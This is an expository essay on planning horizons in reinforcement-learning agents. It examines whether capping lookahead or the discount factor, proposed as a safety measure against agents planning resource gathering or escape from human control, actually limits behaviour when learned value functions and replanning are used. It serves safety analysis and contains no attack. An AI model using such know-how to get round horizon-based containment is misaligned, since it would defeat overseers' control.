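# Why capping an agent's planning horizon may not make it short-sighted: learned value functions and replanning

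## Planning horizons and why a cap might make an agent safer

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it decides what to do. A dog that hears its name will run for a reward a few seconds away but plausibly does nothing for the sake of one several months away, whereas people work now for a holiday next year. *Planning Horizon*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives these examples and classifies artificial agents in the same way. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead, such as two for a doctor with time for one test and one treatment. A robot travelling to some location has an indefinite horizon, because the number of stages is finite but unknown. The part of a legged robot that keeps it upright has an infinite horizon, since the robot can fall over at any time. An agent that looks only one step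 ahead is called greedy, or myopic.

Some people who work on AI safety have proposed deliberately shortening an agent's planning horizon. If an agent ignores everything beyond the next few steps, it has no reason to begin a slow plan to gather resources or escape human control. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) lists "temporal myopia" beside physical confinement as a way to contain a powerful system: if an agent optimises over only k future steps, a checker can in principle decide its decision tree, but the agent is blind to long-term consequences. A horizon cap is also practical because it is a number that a developer can set and an auditor or regulator can ask to see. But "horizon" can refer to several different quantities in an agent, and capping one may leave the others unchanged.

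### Agents, rewards and discounting

The standard terms for describing agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a car's position or a patient's condition), picks an action (such as a direction or a medicine) and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and it may be a table, a neural network or a search procedure. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what would follow each action and so lets the agent try out courses of action before committing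 to one.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most formulations discount that sum, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, does:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁ is the one after it. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight reason to reach it sooner.

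The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum gives a rough time scale in steps, which Chen and colleagues call the effective horizon. Murphy interprets discounting by γ as assuming a probability of 1−γ that the interaction ends at the next step, which makes its expected length about 1/(1−γ) steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of about two seconds.

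| γ | 1/(1−γ), in steps | Steps until a reward loses half its weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 0.90 |

Discounting shrinks the weight of later rewards gradually but never cuts them off. Roughly a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, and a large enough reward can affect the agent's choice from any distance. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100,000 a hundred steps away still outweighs a reward of 2 now. Bounding the rewards prevents this. Chen and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.9 everything from step 100 onwards can add at most 0.0003 to the return. A low discount factor therefore works as a safety limit only if the reward from a single step is also limited.

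Within such bounds the effect on behaviour can be abrupt. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tests two planners, one that values only reward and one that also values information, on problems where gathering evidence before acting is useful. At γ = 0.9 they behaved identically, making about two observations on the Bandit task and about six on the Diagnosis task. At γ = 0.99 the planner that valued information succeeded more often, by 22 percentage points on Bandit and 7 on Diagnosis. The benefit of gathering evidence comes later, and heavier discounting removed it. On a simpler task with a single observation action, both planners succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time whatever the discount.

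### Four places for a cap

The most literal cap limits lookahead depth, H, the number of future steps a planner explicitly simulates before choosing an action. Suppose a factory robot can make one part per step by hand, or spend three steps building a machine that then makes five parts per step indefinitely. A planner with H = 3 compares three parts with none and works by hand. With H = 4, it compares four parts with five and builds the machine, even though its goal and world model are the same.

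A low discount factor affects the same choice differently. Over an endless run, working by hand is worth 1/(1−γ) and the machine is worth 5γ³/(1−γ), so the machine is worth more when γ³ exceeds 0.2, or γ exceeds about 0.585. An agent with γ = 0.6 has an effective horizon of 2.5 steps, which is less than the time it takes to build the machine. It still builds the machine, because the five parts per step continue forever and, even after discounting, are worth more than working by hand.

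Lowering γ does not always make an agent more careful. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a small example in which the right branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero when γ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5. The agent avoids this branch when γ is very small or very large, but takes it in between, where the gain counts for much more than the later loss. Someone who lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.5 to make this agent safer would have taught it to take the harmful branch.

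A developer can also cap the horizon during training. In myopic training, the learning algorithm credits each action only with the rewards of the next few steps, or of the present step alone. This limit applies while the network's weights are being updated, and it need not match any limit on the agent's later search. Even the discount factor can differ between uses. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) cites earlier work in which it helps to plan with one discount factor and evaluate the results with another.

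A developer can also limit how long the agent runs. Murphy notes that when the length of a task is fixed and known, discounting is unnecessary and γ can be 1. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that the length is often unknown beforehand, because how long people keep an agent running depends on how good its outputs are. It adds that using a discount factor does not avoid an arbitrary choice, since it introduces another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ). As an alternative, it considers a form of discounting in which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

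An agent can easily run for much longer than it plans ahead. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) describes an agent that plans over a fixed effective horizon of τ steps, by setting γ to 1 − 1/τ, and operates for a far longer time T. That agent is only a teaching example, and the paper's main design raises γ towards 1 as data accumulate, so that the agent plans further ahead as its predictions improve. This is sensible, but anyone who relies on γ as a cap would have to make sure that it stays at the value they set.

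All four caps differ from a limit on search effort, meaning the number of possibilities that the planner examines. With four actions to choose from at each step there are just over a million different ten-step sequences. A planner that samples a thousand of them looks ten steps ahead with little work; a planner that goes through all 4,096 six-step sequences works four times as hard and sees less far. The two quantities do move together when the search is exhaustive. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* defines a planning window W as the shortest lookahead that suffices for optimal behaviour, and proves that some algorithm can then manage with at most T²·Aᵂ samples, where T is the length of the task and A the number of actions. Each extra step of depth multiplies that bound by A. A selective search escapes the multiplication, so a limit on computing power does not by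 itself limit how far ahead an agent looks. (Confusingly, the "effective horizon" in that paper's title has nothing to do with 1/(1−γ). It is an exponent that takes the place of W in a similar bound, and it came out smaller than W in 82 per cent of the problems in the paper's collection.)

### Holtman's short-sighted agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Koen Holtman, 2021) gives a precise version of the safety case for capping lookahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, refers to hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. Holtman is mainly concerned about goals that are slightly wrong. A very powerful system may achieve an under-specified goal perfectly and do a great deal of damage in the process.

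Holtman describes an agent using two worlds. The learning world is the environment in which the agent acts and collects observations. The planning world is a projection of the future that the agent builds from its learned world model, starting from the present state. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the learning world. Designers normally want the projection to be as accurate as possible, but Holtman makes it inaccurate on purpose, hence the term "counterfactual". His simplest design is the short-time-horizon agent, whose planning world stops after N steps. N limits how far ahead the agent looks, but the agent continues acting in the learning world indefinitely.

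The same paper also describes the reverse arrangement, in which a safety interlock stops another of Holtman's agents after a set number of steps, in case human oversight has become incapacitated. That agent's planning world has no interlock and no end, so the agent plans as though it would run forever. It has no direct incentive to prevent the stop, because the stop does not exist in the future it plans for.

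Holtman claims three benefits for the short horizon. One is that the agent will never set long-term plans in motion, meaning it will not invest in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps. This simplifies oversight, because people who interpret the agent's actions and try to foresee bad outcomes have fewer possible purposes to consider. For example, people overseeing the factory robot with H = 3 can rule out that it is building a machine. The claim covers only what the agent does on purpose. Its actions can still have good or bad effects after step N, and the agent is indifferent to them.

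The short horizon also makes it easier to write a reward function that is safe enough. If the function misvalues events that can happen only in the far future, the mistake has no immediate consequences for safety, because the planner doesn't consider those events. But valuing those events correctly has no effect either. In the fork with the late loss of 50, a planner that looks two steps ahead takes the gain, however well the designer chose the penalty on the third step.

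The remaining benefit is that humans can exploit the agent's short-sightedness in an all-out fight. They could, for instance, set a trap that takes effect only after N + 1 steps, or outlast an agent that never stockpiles supplies. The size of this benefit depends on what the agent can do within N steps, so a one-week horizon would not help humans against a system that could win in an afternoon.

All of these benefits depend on the agent ignoring everything beyond N steps when it chooses an action. This holds in Holtman's definitions because the policy is the exact optimum of the truncated planning world. But Holtman notes that computing the exact optimum is usually intractable, so a real agent would have to use a procedure that approximates it reasonably well. The definitions don't specify that procedure or what else it uses.

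*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on agents built on language models, constructs an environment where a planner's success depends on the score it uses to break ties. The planner repeatedly faces the same choice between a good action and a decoy. Neither leads to any reward in the first k steps, but the good action yields a reward on step k + 1 and the decoy does not. A planner that looks only k steps ahead therefore rates them equally and uses a separate score to choose between them. The proof sets that score to favour the decoy, so the planner misses every reward. If the score favoured the good action, the same planner would collect every reward without looking any further ahead.

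Lookahead depth is therefore different from the agent's behavioural horizon, which is how far ahead consequences actually influence its choices, through any component. A capped agent has at least three other possible sources of information about the far future. Its search may add a terminal value, a learned estimate of all the reward beyond the last simulated step. It may replan at every step, so that its planning window moves forward as it acts. And its network may have learned habits in training that increase reward only in the long run. Holtman's agent already replans, since its policy starts a new N-step projection from each state it reaches, but its definition includes neither a terminal value nor trained habits. How useful a cap on lookahead is depends on whether the three benefits remain when the agent replans and when the other two sources are added.

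## How value estimates bring distant rewards into a short lookahead

A planner with a cap on its lookahead depth can still act on rewards beyond the cap if its search ends in a terminal value. Suppose a workshop can either sell or build at each step. Selling earns 1 and changes nothing. Building earns 0 and starts a project that earns 0 for three more steps, then becomes a factory that earns 5 a step forever. This example adds one unpaid step and a discount factor γ of 0.9 to the factory robot's choice.

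Selling forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Building is worth 5 × 0.9⁴/(1 − 0.9) = 32.8, so an agent that considers all future rewards builds immediately.

### The workshop with no terminal value

A planner with no terminal value counts the next H rewards and values everything after them at zero. Up to H = 4, the building plan contains no income. At H = 5 it contains a single payment of 5, worth 3.28 after four steps of discounting. Five sales are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.10, so the planner sells. At H = 6 the building plan contains two payments and is worth 6.23, against 4.69 for the best plan that starts with a sale, so the planner builds.

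Replanning does not change what the five-step planner does here. Selling leaves the workshop as it was, so the planner faces the same choice at every step and always sells. It ends up with 10 instead of 32.8. Holtman's safety case relies on this behaviour, in which the cap rules out an investment whose returns come too late.

### The Bellman equation

A value function V assigns to each state an estimate of the total discounted reward from there on. The optimal value function, V*, gives the exact total under the best possible behaviour. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

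V*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γV*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. If the next state is random, the equation averages V* over the possible next states. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. That next value includes the rewards that come later, so a single number can account for rewards arbitrarily far in the future.

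For the workshop, the equation is easiest to solve backwards from the factory. The factory's value must equal 5 plus 0.9 times itself, so it is 50. The construction stage just before it is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, and the two earlier stages are worth 40.5 and 36.45. In the workshop, building is worth 0.9 × 36.45 = 32.8, while selling once and then building is worth 1 + 0.9 × 32.8 = 30.5.

A planner with these values has an unlimited behavioural horizon even at a lookahead depth of 1. It needs to simulate only one step to compare 32.8 with 30.5 and choose to build, even though the first payment is four steps away and the simulation never reaches the factory.

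One-step lookahead is a special case of a general formula. A planner with lookahead depth H scores each sequence of H actions as follows and carries out the first action of the best sequence:

score = (discounted sum of the next H rewards) + γᴴ × V(state after H steps)

With H = 3, the score is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃). If V is zero everywhere, this is the planner that sells whenever H is below 6. If V equals V*, the planner makes optimal choices for every H. Control engineers use the same formula with a terminal cost in place of V, and game-playing programs use it with an evaluation of the board position.

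### Learning the values in one-step updates

The values above came from solving the equation by hand. A standard algorithm, value iteration, reaches them by repetition. It starts every state's value at zero. In each sweep, it replaces every state's value with the best available r + γV(s′), using the values from the previous sweep. After one sweep, each state's value is the most the agent can earn from there in one step, and after two sweeps it is the most the agent can earn in two steps. The table gives the two quantities the algorithm compares in the workshop at each sweep.

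| Sweep | Sell | Build | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | Sell |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0 | Sell |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0 | Sell |
| 4 | 3.44 | 0 | Sell |
| 5 | 4.10 | 3.28 | Sell |
| 6 | 4.69 | 6.23 | Build |
| 7 | 6.61 | 8.89 | Build |
| After endless sweeps | 30.5 | 32.8 | Build |

The choice flips at the sixth sweep. The numbers match those from six-step lookahead without a terminal value because k sweeps starting from zero carry out the same calculation as a k-step search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes multi-step lookahead as value iteration for all but one of the steps, followed by a greedy choice.

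The planner's effective horizon is therefore its lookahead depth plus the number of sweeps. With H = 2 and a value table after four sweeps, it chooses exactly as a six-step planner with no table would, so it chooses to build. After a thousand sweeps, it behaves like a planner that searches 1,002 steps ahead. A cap on H limits only the search at the moment of choice, not the earlier sweeps.

Value iteration needs a model that predicts the reward and the next state for every action. Temporal-difference learning does without one and adjusts the values as the agent acts. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it makes this update:

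V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one that includes a reward the agent has received. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that gap each update closes. Suppose α is 0.5, the factory has an estimated value of 20, and the last construction stage has an estimated value of 0. When the agent moves from that stage to the factory, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the stage's value rises to 9. On the next visit it rises to 13.5, if the factory's estimate has not changed.

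Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. Each update only has to look one state ahead, but over many updates the effect of a distant reward spreads backwards from the factory to the last construction stage, then to the one before it, and eventually to the decision to build.

This basic update estimates the value of whatever policy the agent follows while learning. An agent that always sells would learn a value of 10 for the workshop and nothing about the construction stages. Other versions, such as Q-learning, use the best next action in the target instead of the one the agent took, so their estimates approach V* as long as the agent tries every action often enough.

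### Long-range values from short fragments

Agents usually train on long tasks in fragments, because developers often reset the environment after a fixed number of steps and many algorithms process only a few steps at a time. Whether this shortens the agent's horizon depends on how the algorithm treats the last step of each fragment.

Suppose the workshop agent learns from three-step fragments whose starting points cover every state. No fragment contains both the decision to build and the first payment. If the algorithm bootstraps at the end of each fragment, the last update still uses r + γV(s′), so its estimates converge to the exact values and the agent builds.

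If the algorithm treats the cut as the end of the task, the target for the last update is r alone. When every state is equally likely to come last in a fragment, a third of each state's updates leave out the next state's value. The average weight on that value falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the factory's estimated value falls from 50 to 12.5. Building beats selling only if 5γ⁴ exceeds 1, which requires a weight above 0.669, so this agent sells. The two agents use the same data and nominal discount factor, and differ only in how they handle the last step of each fragment.

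Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out when each treatment is correct. If the time limit belongs to the task, the algorithm should treat it as a real ending and give the agent the remaining time as an input, because the same state is worth less when little time is left. If the limit exists only to make the training experience more varied, the algorithm should bootstrap from the state at which the fragment stops. On several control tasks, handling the limits in this way made existing algorithms perform better and train more stably. An auditor therefore cannot infer an agent's behavioural horizon from the length of its training episodes without also knowing what happens at the cut. (Fixed-horizon value functions, which count rewards only up to a set number of steps, are a different design and do impose a limit.)

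*Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) describes DreamerV3, which applies the same idea at a much larger scale. DreamerV3 learns a world model from experience and then trains its policy on imagined rollouts, sequences of events that the model generates. Each rollout is only about 15 steps long, and a learned value function, the critic, estimates the rewards after the last step.

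DreamerV3 collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. An episode can last 36,000 steps, or half an hour of play, but each imagined rollout covers only 15. The critic's discount factor of 0.997 gives it an effective horizon of 333 steps, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5 per cent of its weight. To cover the remaining distance, the task gives a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, such as making a wooden pickaxe. Because the critic looks so much further ahead than the rollout, someone who knew only the rollout length would underestimate the policy's behavioural horizon by a factor of 20 or more.

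### What an error in the values costs

Exact values are infeasible to compute in large problems, so it matters how much a planner loses by using inaccurate ones. Suppose V is off by at most ε in any state and the planner's model is exact.

One sweep of value iteration shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, because each new value is a known reward plus γ times an old value. H sweeps shrink it by γᴴ, as *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) notes in its analysis of robots that combine planning with learned values. Since H-step lookahead performs the same calculation as H sweeps, the planner's score for each possible first action is off by at most γᴴε. In the worst case, the score of a poor action is too high by that amount and the score of the best action is too low by the same amount. Choosing the poor action then costs at most 2γᴴε. The planner may make a mistake of this size at every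 step, and the discounted sum of all these losses gives the bound:

loss ≤ 2γᴴε/(1 − γ)

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* gives this bound for H = 1 and notes that the loss equals it in some problems. For longer lookahead, both that paper and *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) give a smaller bound, with 1 − γᴴ in the denominator. The smaller bound allows for one mistake every H steps, which fits a planner that carries out its whole plan before replanning. A planner that replans after every step can make a new mistake each step, so 1 − γ is the safe denominator.

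At γ = 0.99, five steps of lookahead multiply the bound by 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, which lowers it from 200ε to 190ε. Lookahead alone would need 69 steps to halve the bound, but halving the error in the value estimates halves it at any depth. When an agent's effective horizon is long and its search is short, its performance therefore depends mostly on the value estimates.

Under this bound, the more accurate the value estimates are, the closer a capped planner's return must come to that of an agent with no cap, even if H is low. Engineers read this as a guarantee of good performance, but it is a warning for anyone relying on the cap to keep an agent short-sighted.

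The bound also applies to a planner with no terminal value. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* points out that ε can then be as large as the whole discounted future reward, which is on the order of the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ. In the workshop, leaving out V causes an error of 50 at the factory, which gives a bound of about 590 for H = 5. This bound is too loose to be useful, because no policy there can lose more than 50, and the five-step planner loses 22.8.

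Such looseness is common. Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) remark in *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control* that standard bounds of this kind may be too conservative to reflect true performance. They study model-predictive control (MPC), an engineering method that plans a few steps, carries out the first and plans again. For linear systems with quadratic costs and a suitable class of terminal costs, they prove that the loss is at most a constant times the square of the error in the terminal cost, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

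*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that one-step lookahead with an approximate value function amounts to one step of Newton's method towards solving the Bellman equation. Newton's method is a classical way to solve equations in which each step roughly squares a small error. The values come from training beforehand, and the lookahead corrects part of their error when the agent chooses an action. A rough estimate can therefore be enough for nearly optimal long-run behaviour.

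In the workshop, building scores 2.28 more than selling when the values are exact, so a one-step planner still builds if every estimate is within 1.26 of the truth. An error that is the same in all states does not change the choice, however large it is, because it adds the same amount to both scores.

Errors that differ from state to state can cause losses that accumulate over many steps. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) constructs a chain of states in which the agent can either finish at zero cost or continue to the next state at a small cost. The estimates make finishing look worse than it is by ε and continuing look better than it is by ε. If continuing costs slightly less than 2ε, the agent continues at every state in the chain. With ε = 1, a cost of 1.9 per step and a chain of 100 states, the total cost is 190 when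 it could have been zero, even though no estimate is off by more than 1. The paper uses this chain to prove that the factor of 2 in its bound for undiscounted problems cannot be lowered.

### How often rough values are enough

Evidence from benchmarks suggests that even very crude values can make a short lookahead optimal. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) assembled 155 tasks from common reinforcement learning benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on the Procgen collection of generated games and 33 on small grid worlds. They enumerated every state of every task, tens of millions in some, so they could calculate exact values.

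Each action's value was then calculated on the assumption that all later actions would be random. The one-step choice of always taking the action with the highest value was optimal at every point in 104 of the 155 tasks, or about two-thirds.

The workshop has the same property. If the agent chose between selling and building by tossing a coin, the workshop would be worth 30.7. Selling now would then score 28.7 and building 32.8, so a greedy agent would build. The coin-tossing policy is poor, but it eventually builds, so its values include the reward from the factory.

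| One-step choice on random-policy values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| Not optimal | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this result with that of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used learning algorithm, after training it for five million steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 77 per cent of the tasks where the one-step choice was optimal and in 29 per cent of the others. In most of the tasks where PPO succeeded but the one-step choice failed, looking a few steps further ahead with the random policy's values also succeeded.

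The paper's "effective horizon" generalises this finding. Its test algorithm tries every sequence of k actions and estimates the value at the end of each by averaging the returns of m random continuations. With A available actions, that takes Aᵏ × m continuations, which equals the number of action sequences in an exhaustive search of k + log_A(m) steps. The effective horizon is roughly the smallest value of k + log_A(m) at which the algorithm reliably identifies the best next action. The tasks last 10 to 200 steps, and in most of them the effective horizon is much shorter than the task.

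These results are limited to 155 deterministic tasks, some of them shortened to keep the number of states manageable. A random policy is also useful only where random behaviour sometimes reaches the reward, so it would give an agent almost no information about a plan that needs fifty correct moves in a row. But where the property holds, an agent capped at one step of lookahead still behaves optimally over the entire task, and it needs only an average over random play.

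In *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, a simulated humanoid has to stand up from the floor. A planner with a short lookahead and no learned values quickly gets it to sit up, but cannot find the sequence of movements from sitting to standing. With the same lookahead and a value function learned from experience, the planner gets it to stand up consistently. The paper also reports a test without any rewards inside the 64-step lookahead, so the planner chose movements only by the learned value of the final state. That value was still enough to guide the humanoid.

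### When the model is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the planner predicts the next states correctly. A learned model makes mistakes, which accumulate over a longer simulation but can affect even a one-step planner. For the one-step case, *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound that multiplies part of the model error by the gap between the highest and lowest state values, since predicting the wrong next state matters more when states differ widely in value.

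For H steps, *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* adds the model error to the value error γᴴε. If the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most m, rewards reach at most R and values at most V_max, *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) writes the model term as:

Rm(γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)γᴴ⁻¹) + γᴴHmV_max

The model term grows almost in proportion to H as long as γᴴ stays close to 1. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards are at most 1, values are at most 100, the model error is 0.001 and the value error is 5. Going from one step of lookahead to five reduces the value term from 4.95 to 4.75 but raises the model term from 0.10 to 0.49, so the total rises from 5.05 to 5.24. With a perfect model, the longer lookahead would have been better.

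A lower discount factor can help for a similar reason. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the discount factor an agent plans with from the one its designers use to judge the result. When the agent has estimated its model from limited data, planning with a lower factor than the designers' can produce a better policy, even when that policy is judged by the designers' factor.

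The proposed explanation is overfitting, the tendency of a flexible learner to fit chance patterns in its data. If rewards are known and γ is 0, only one policy can be optimal (barring ties), whatever the model predicts about later states. As γ rises, so does the number of policies that could be optimal, which with ten states and two actions grows from one to at least 256 out of 1,024. The more such policies there are, the greater the chance that errors in the model make a bad one look best.

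Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size and judged the results with a discount factor of 0.99. They estimated each model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short sequences of random actions. On average, the best planning factor was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. Another experiment capped lookahead depth directly. The planner had an accurate model of RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, but could sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. It always earned the most with an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

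Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend the argument to agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. They use the Blackwell discount factor, the value of γ above which the optimal policy no longer changes. For the workshop it is 0.669, so planning with 0.9 or 0.99 leads to the same choice. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states each and grouped the states into fewer and fewer observations. The Blackwell factor tended to fall as the agent could tell fewer states apart. When it could not tell any apart, planning with γ = 0 did not worsen its results.

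They also trained 150 agents with PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. With perfect sensors, 0.98 gave the best results. With slight sensor noise, some of the lower factors did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

Developers thus have a reason unrelated to safety to keep horizons short. But this reason weakens as models, data and sensors improve, because the best-performing horizon gets longer. A developer who capped the horizon for performance would later have the same motive to raise the cap.

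### Where value estimates fail

A value estimate can extend an agent's behavioural horizon only as far as its training allows. Suppose the developer always resets the workshop to its starting state after three steps. The agent can reach the last construction stage but never the factory, so it never receives a payment of 5. If its value estimates started at zero, those for the construction stages stay at zero, and a one-step planner sells. Bootstrapping where the episode is cut off does not help, because the agent has never received the factory's reward and no estimate reflects it. The limit on episode length therefore acts as a horizon cap, at least until the agent runs for longer after deployment and continues to learn.

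That protection is weaker if V is a neural network. A table keeps the value of an unvisited state unchanged, but training a network on one state changes its estimates for many others, and its estimate for a state it has never encountered can be too low or too high.

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, measured the consequences of such errors in Atari games. They added a short search before each action to agents that already had superhuman scores, using the agents' own learned values at the end of each branch. The search used an exact simulator, so model errors could not affect the results. Scores fell in many games and at many search depths, sometimes to the level of random play, and one-step search did particularly badly.

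In one position in the game Breakout, the ball is dropping to the left. The agent correctly moves left when it uses its learned values directly, but a one-step search, which simulates each move and looks up the value of the state that follows, chooses right. During training the agent had nearly always moved left in such positions, so its value for the state after "left" was realistic, and low because it was about to lose the ball. The agent had rarely seen the state after "right", and the network gave that state a more ordinary, higher value. Over whole games, the agent and its one-step search agreed on only 18 per cent of moves in Breakout and 2 per cent in another game, Frostbite.

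Searching over many branches makes the problem worse, because a planner picks the branch with the highest score, and high scores are often partly luck. If ten options are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. With a thousand options, the excess is about 3.2. States with noisier estimates are more likely to score highest by chance, which favours the rarely visited states that the agent knows least about. Discounting counteracts this by shrinking the weight of the terminal value as the search gets deeper.

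Hallak and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a penalty from branches that begin with a move the trained agent would not have made. The penalty grows with the estimated noise in those branches. After the correction, scores rose steadily with search depth, and in several games they more than doubled without any retraining.

Overestimation does not make an agent short-sighted. A one-step planner in the workshop that overrated the construction stages would start to build even if the finished factory earned nothing. It would give up income now for a distant reward that does not exist, and an observer who knew only that H = 1 would have no reason to expect this.

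## Game-tree search that stops at a learned evaluation

For decades, game-playing programs have stopped their searches after a few moves and scored the resulting positions with a learned evaluation. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon trained a neural network to evaluate positions, using temporal-difference learning on games against itself. Its versions searched one to three plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and used the network to score the positions they reached. Searching further in backgammon takes much more computation, because two dice have 21 distinct rolls and each roll allows different moves. Despite their short searches, the later versions played about as well as the best human players.

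Go has no dice but far more moves. The first player can choose any of 361 points, which gives 129,960 possible pairs of opening moves. Go programs used to estimate the value of a position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, this brought them to amateur strength before progress stalled. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, added neural networks that evaluate positions and suggest moves, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. According to DeepMind (2017), it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

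### One AlphaZero simulation

AlphaZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. Each simulation normally adds one position to the tree. For each position, a neural network outputs a prior probability P for each move, computed without any search, and a value v that estimates the outcome of the game.

A simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree. At each position s, it takes the move a with the highest total of:

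Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

In this formula, called pUCT, N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from s, N(s) is the number that took any move from s, and Q(s, a) is the average value that followed move a. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits, and c scales it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) uses AlphaZero's constants, which keep c between 1.25 and 1.29 in a search of 800 simulations.

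Suppose a position has three legal moves and 16 simulations have passed through it, with values on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win):

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.231 | 0.731 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.775 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.250 | 0.700 |

The next simulation takes move B. B has the lowest average of the three moves, but it has had only a quarter as many visits as A, and its prior is three times C's.

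When a simulation tries a move that no earlier simulation has tried from that position, it adds the resulting position to the tree, and the network evaluates the new position. The simulation stops there instead of playing to the end of the game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the same step in AlphaGo Zero, which ran 1,600 simulations for each move.

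In the last step, the backup, the search adds one visit to every move on the path and averages the new value into that move's Q. If the new position below B has a value of 0.8, B's average rises from 0.40 to (3 × 0.40 + 0.8)/4 = 0.50, and the search chooses B again in the next simulation. After the final simulation, AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

The search therefore has no fixed depth. It goes deeper along moves that keep scoring well and visits others once or not at all. AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations could reach at most about one in eighty of the two-move openings, so the priors largely determine which ones the search examines.

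The value network matters even more here than in the workshop example. Go and chess give no reward until the game ends, and AlphaZero does not discount. Until the end of the game is within reach, the next H rewards in the H-step lookahead formula therefore sum to zero, and the score is V(state after H steps). If V were zero everywhere, the search would rate all moves equally during that time. When a simulation does reach the end, AlphaZero uses the actual result. In the opening and middle game, the search gets all its information about who will win from the network.

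### Search results as training targets

The search also improves the network. For each move of a game against itself, AlphaZero records the position, the share π of the search's visits that went to each move, and the final result z. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a)

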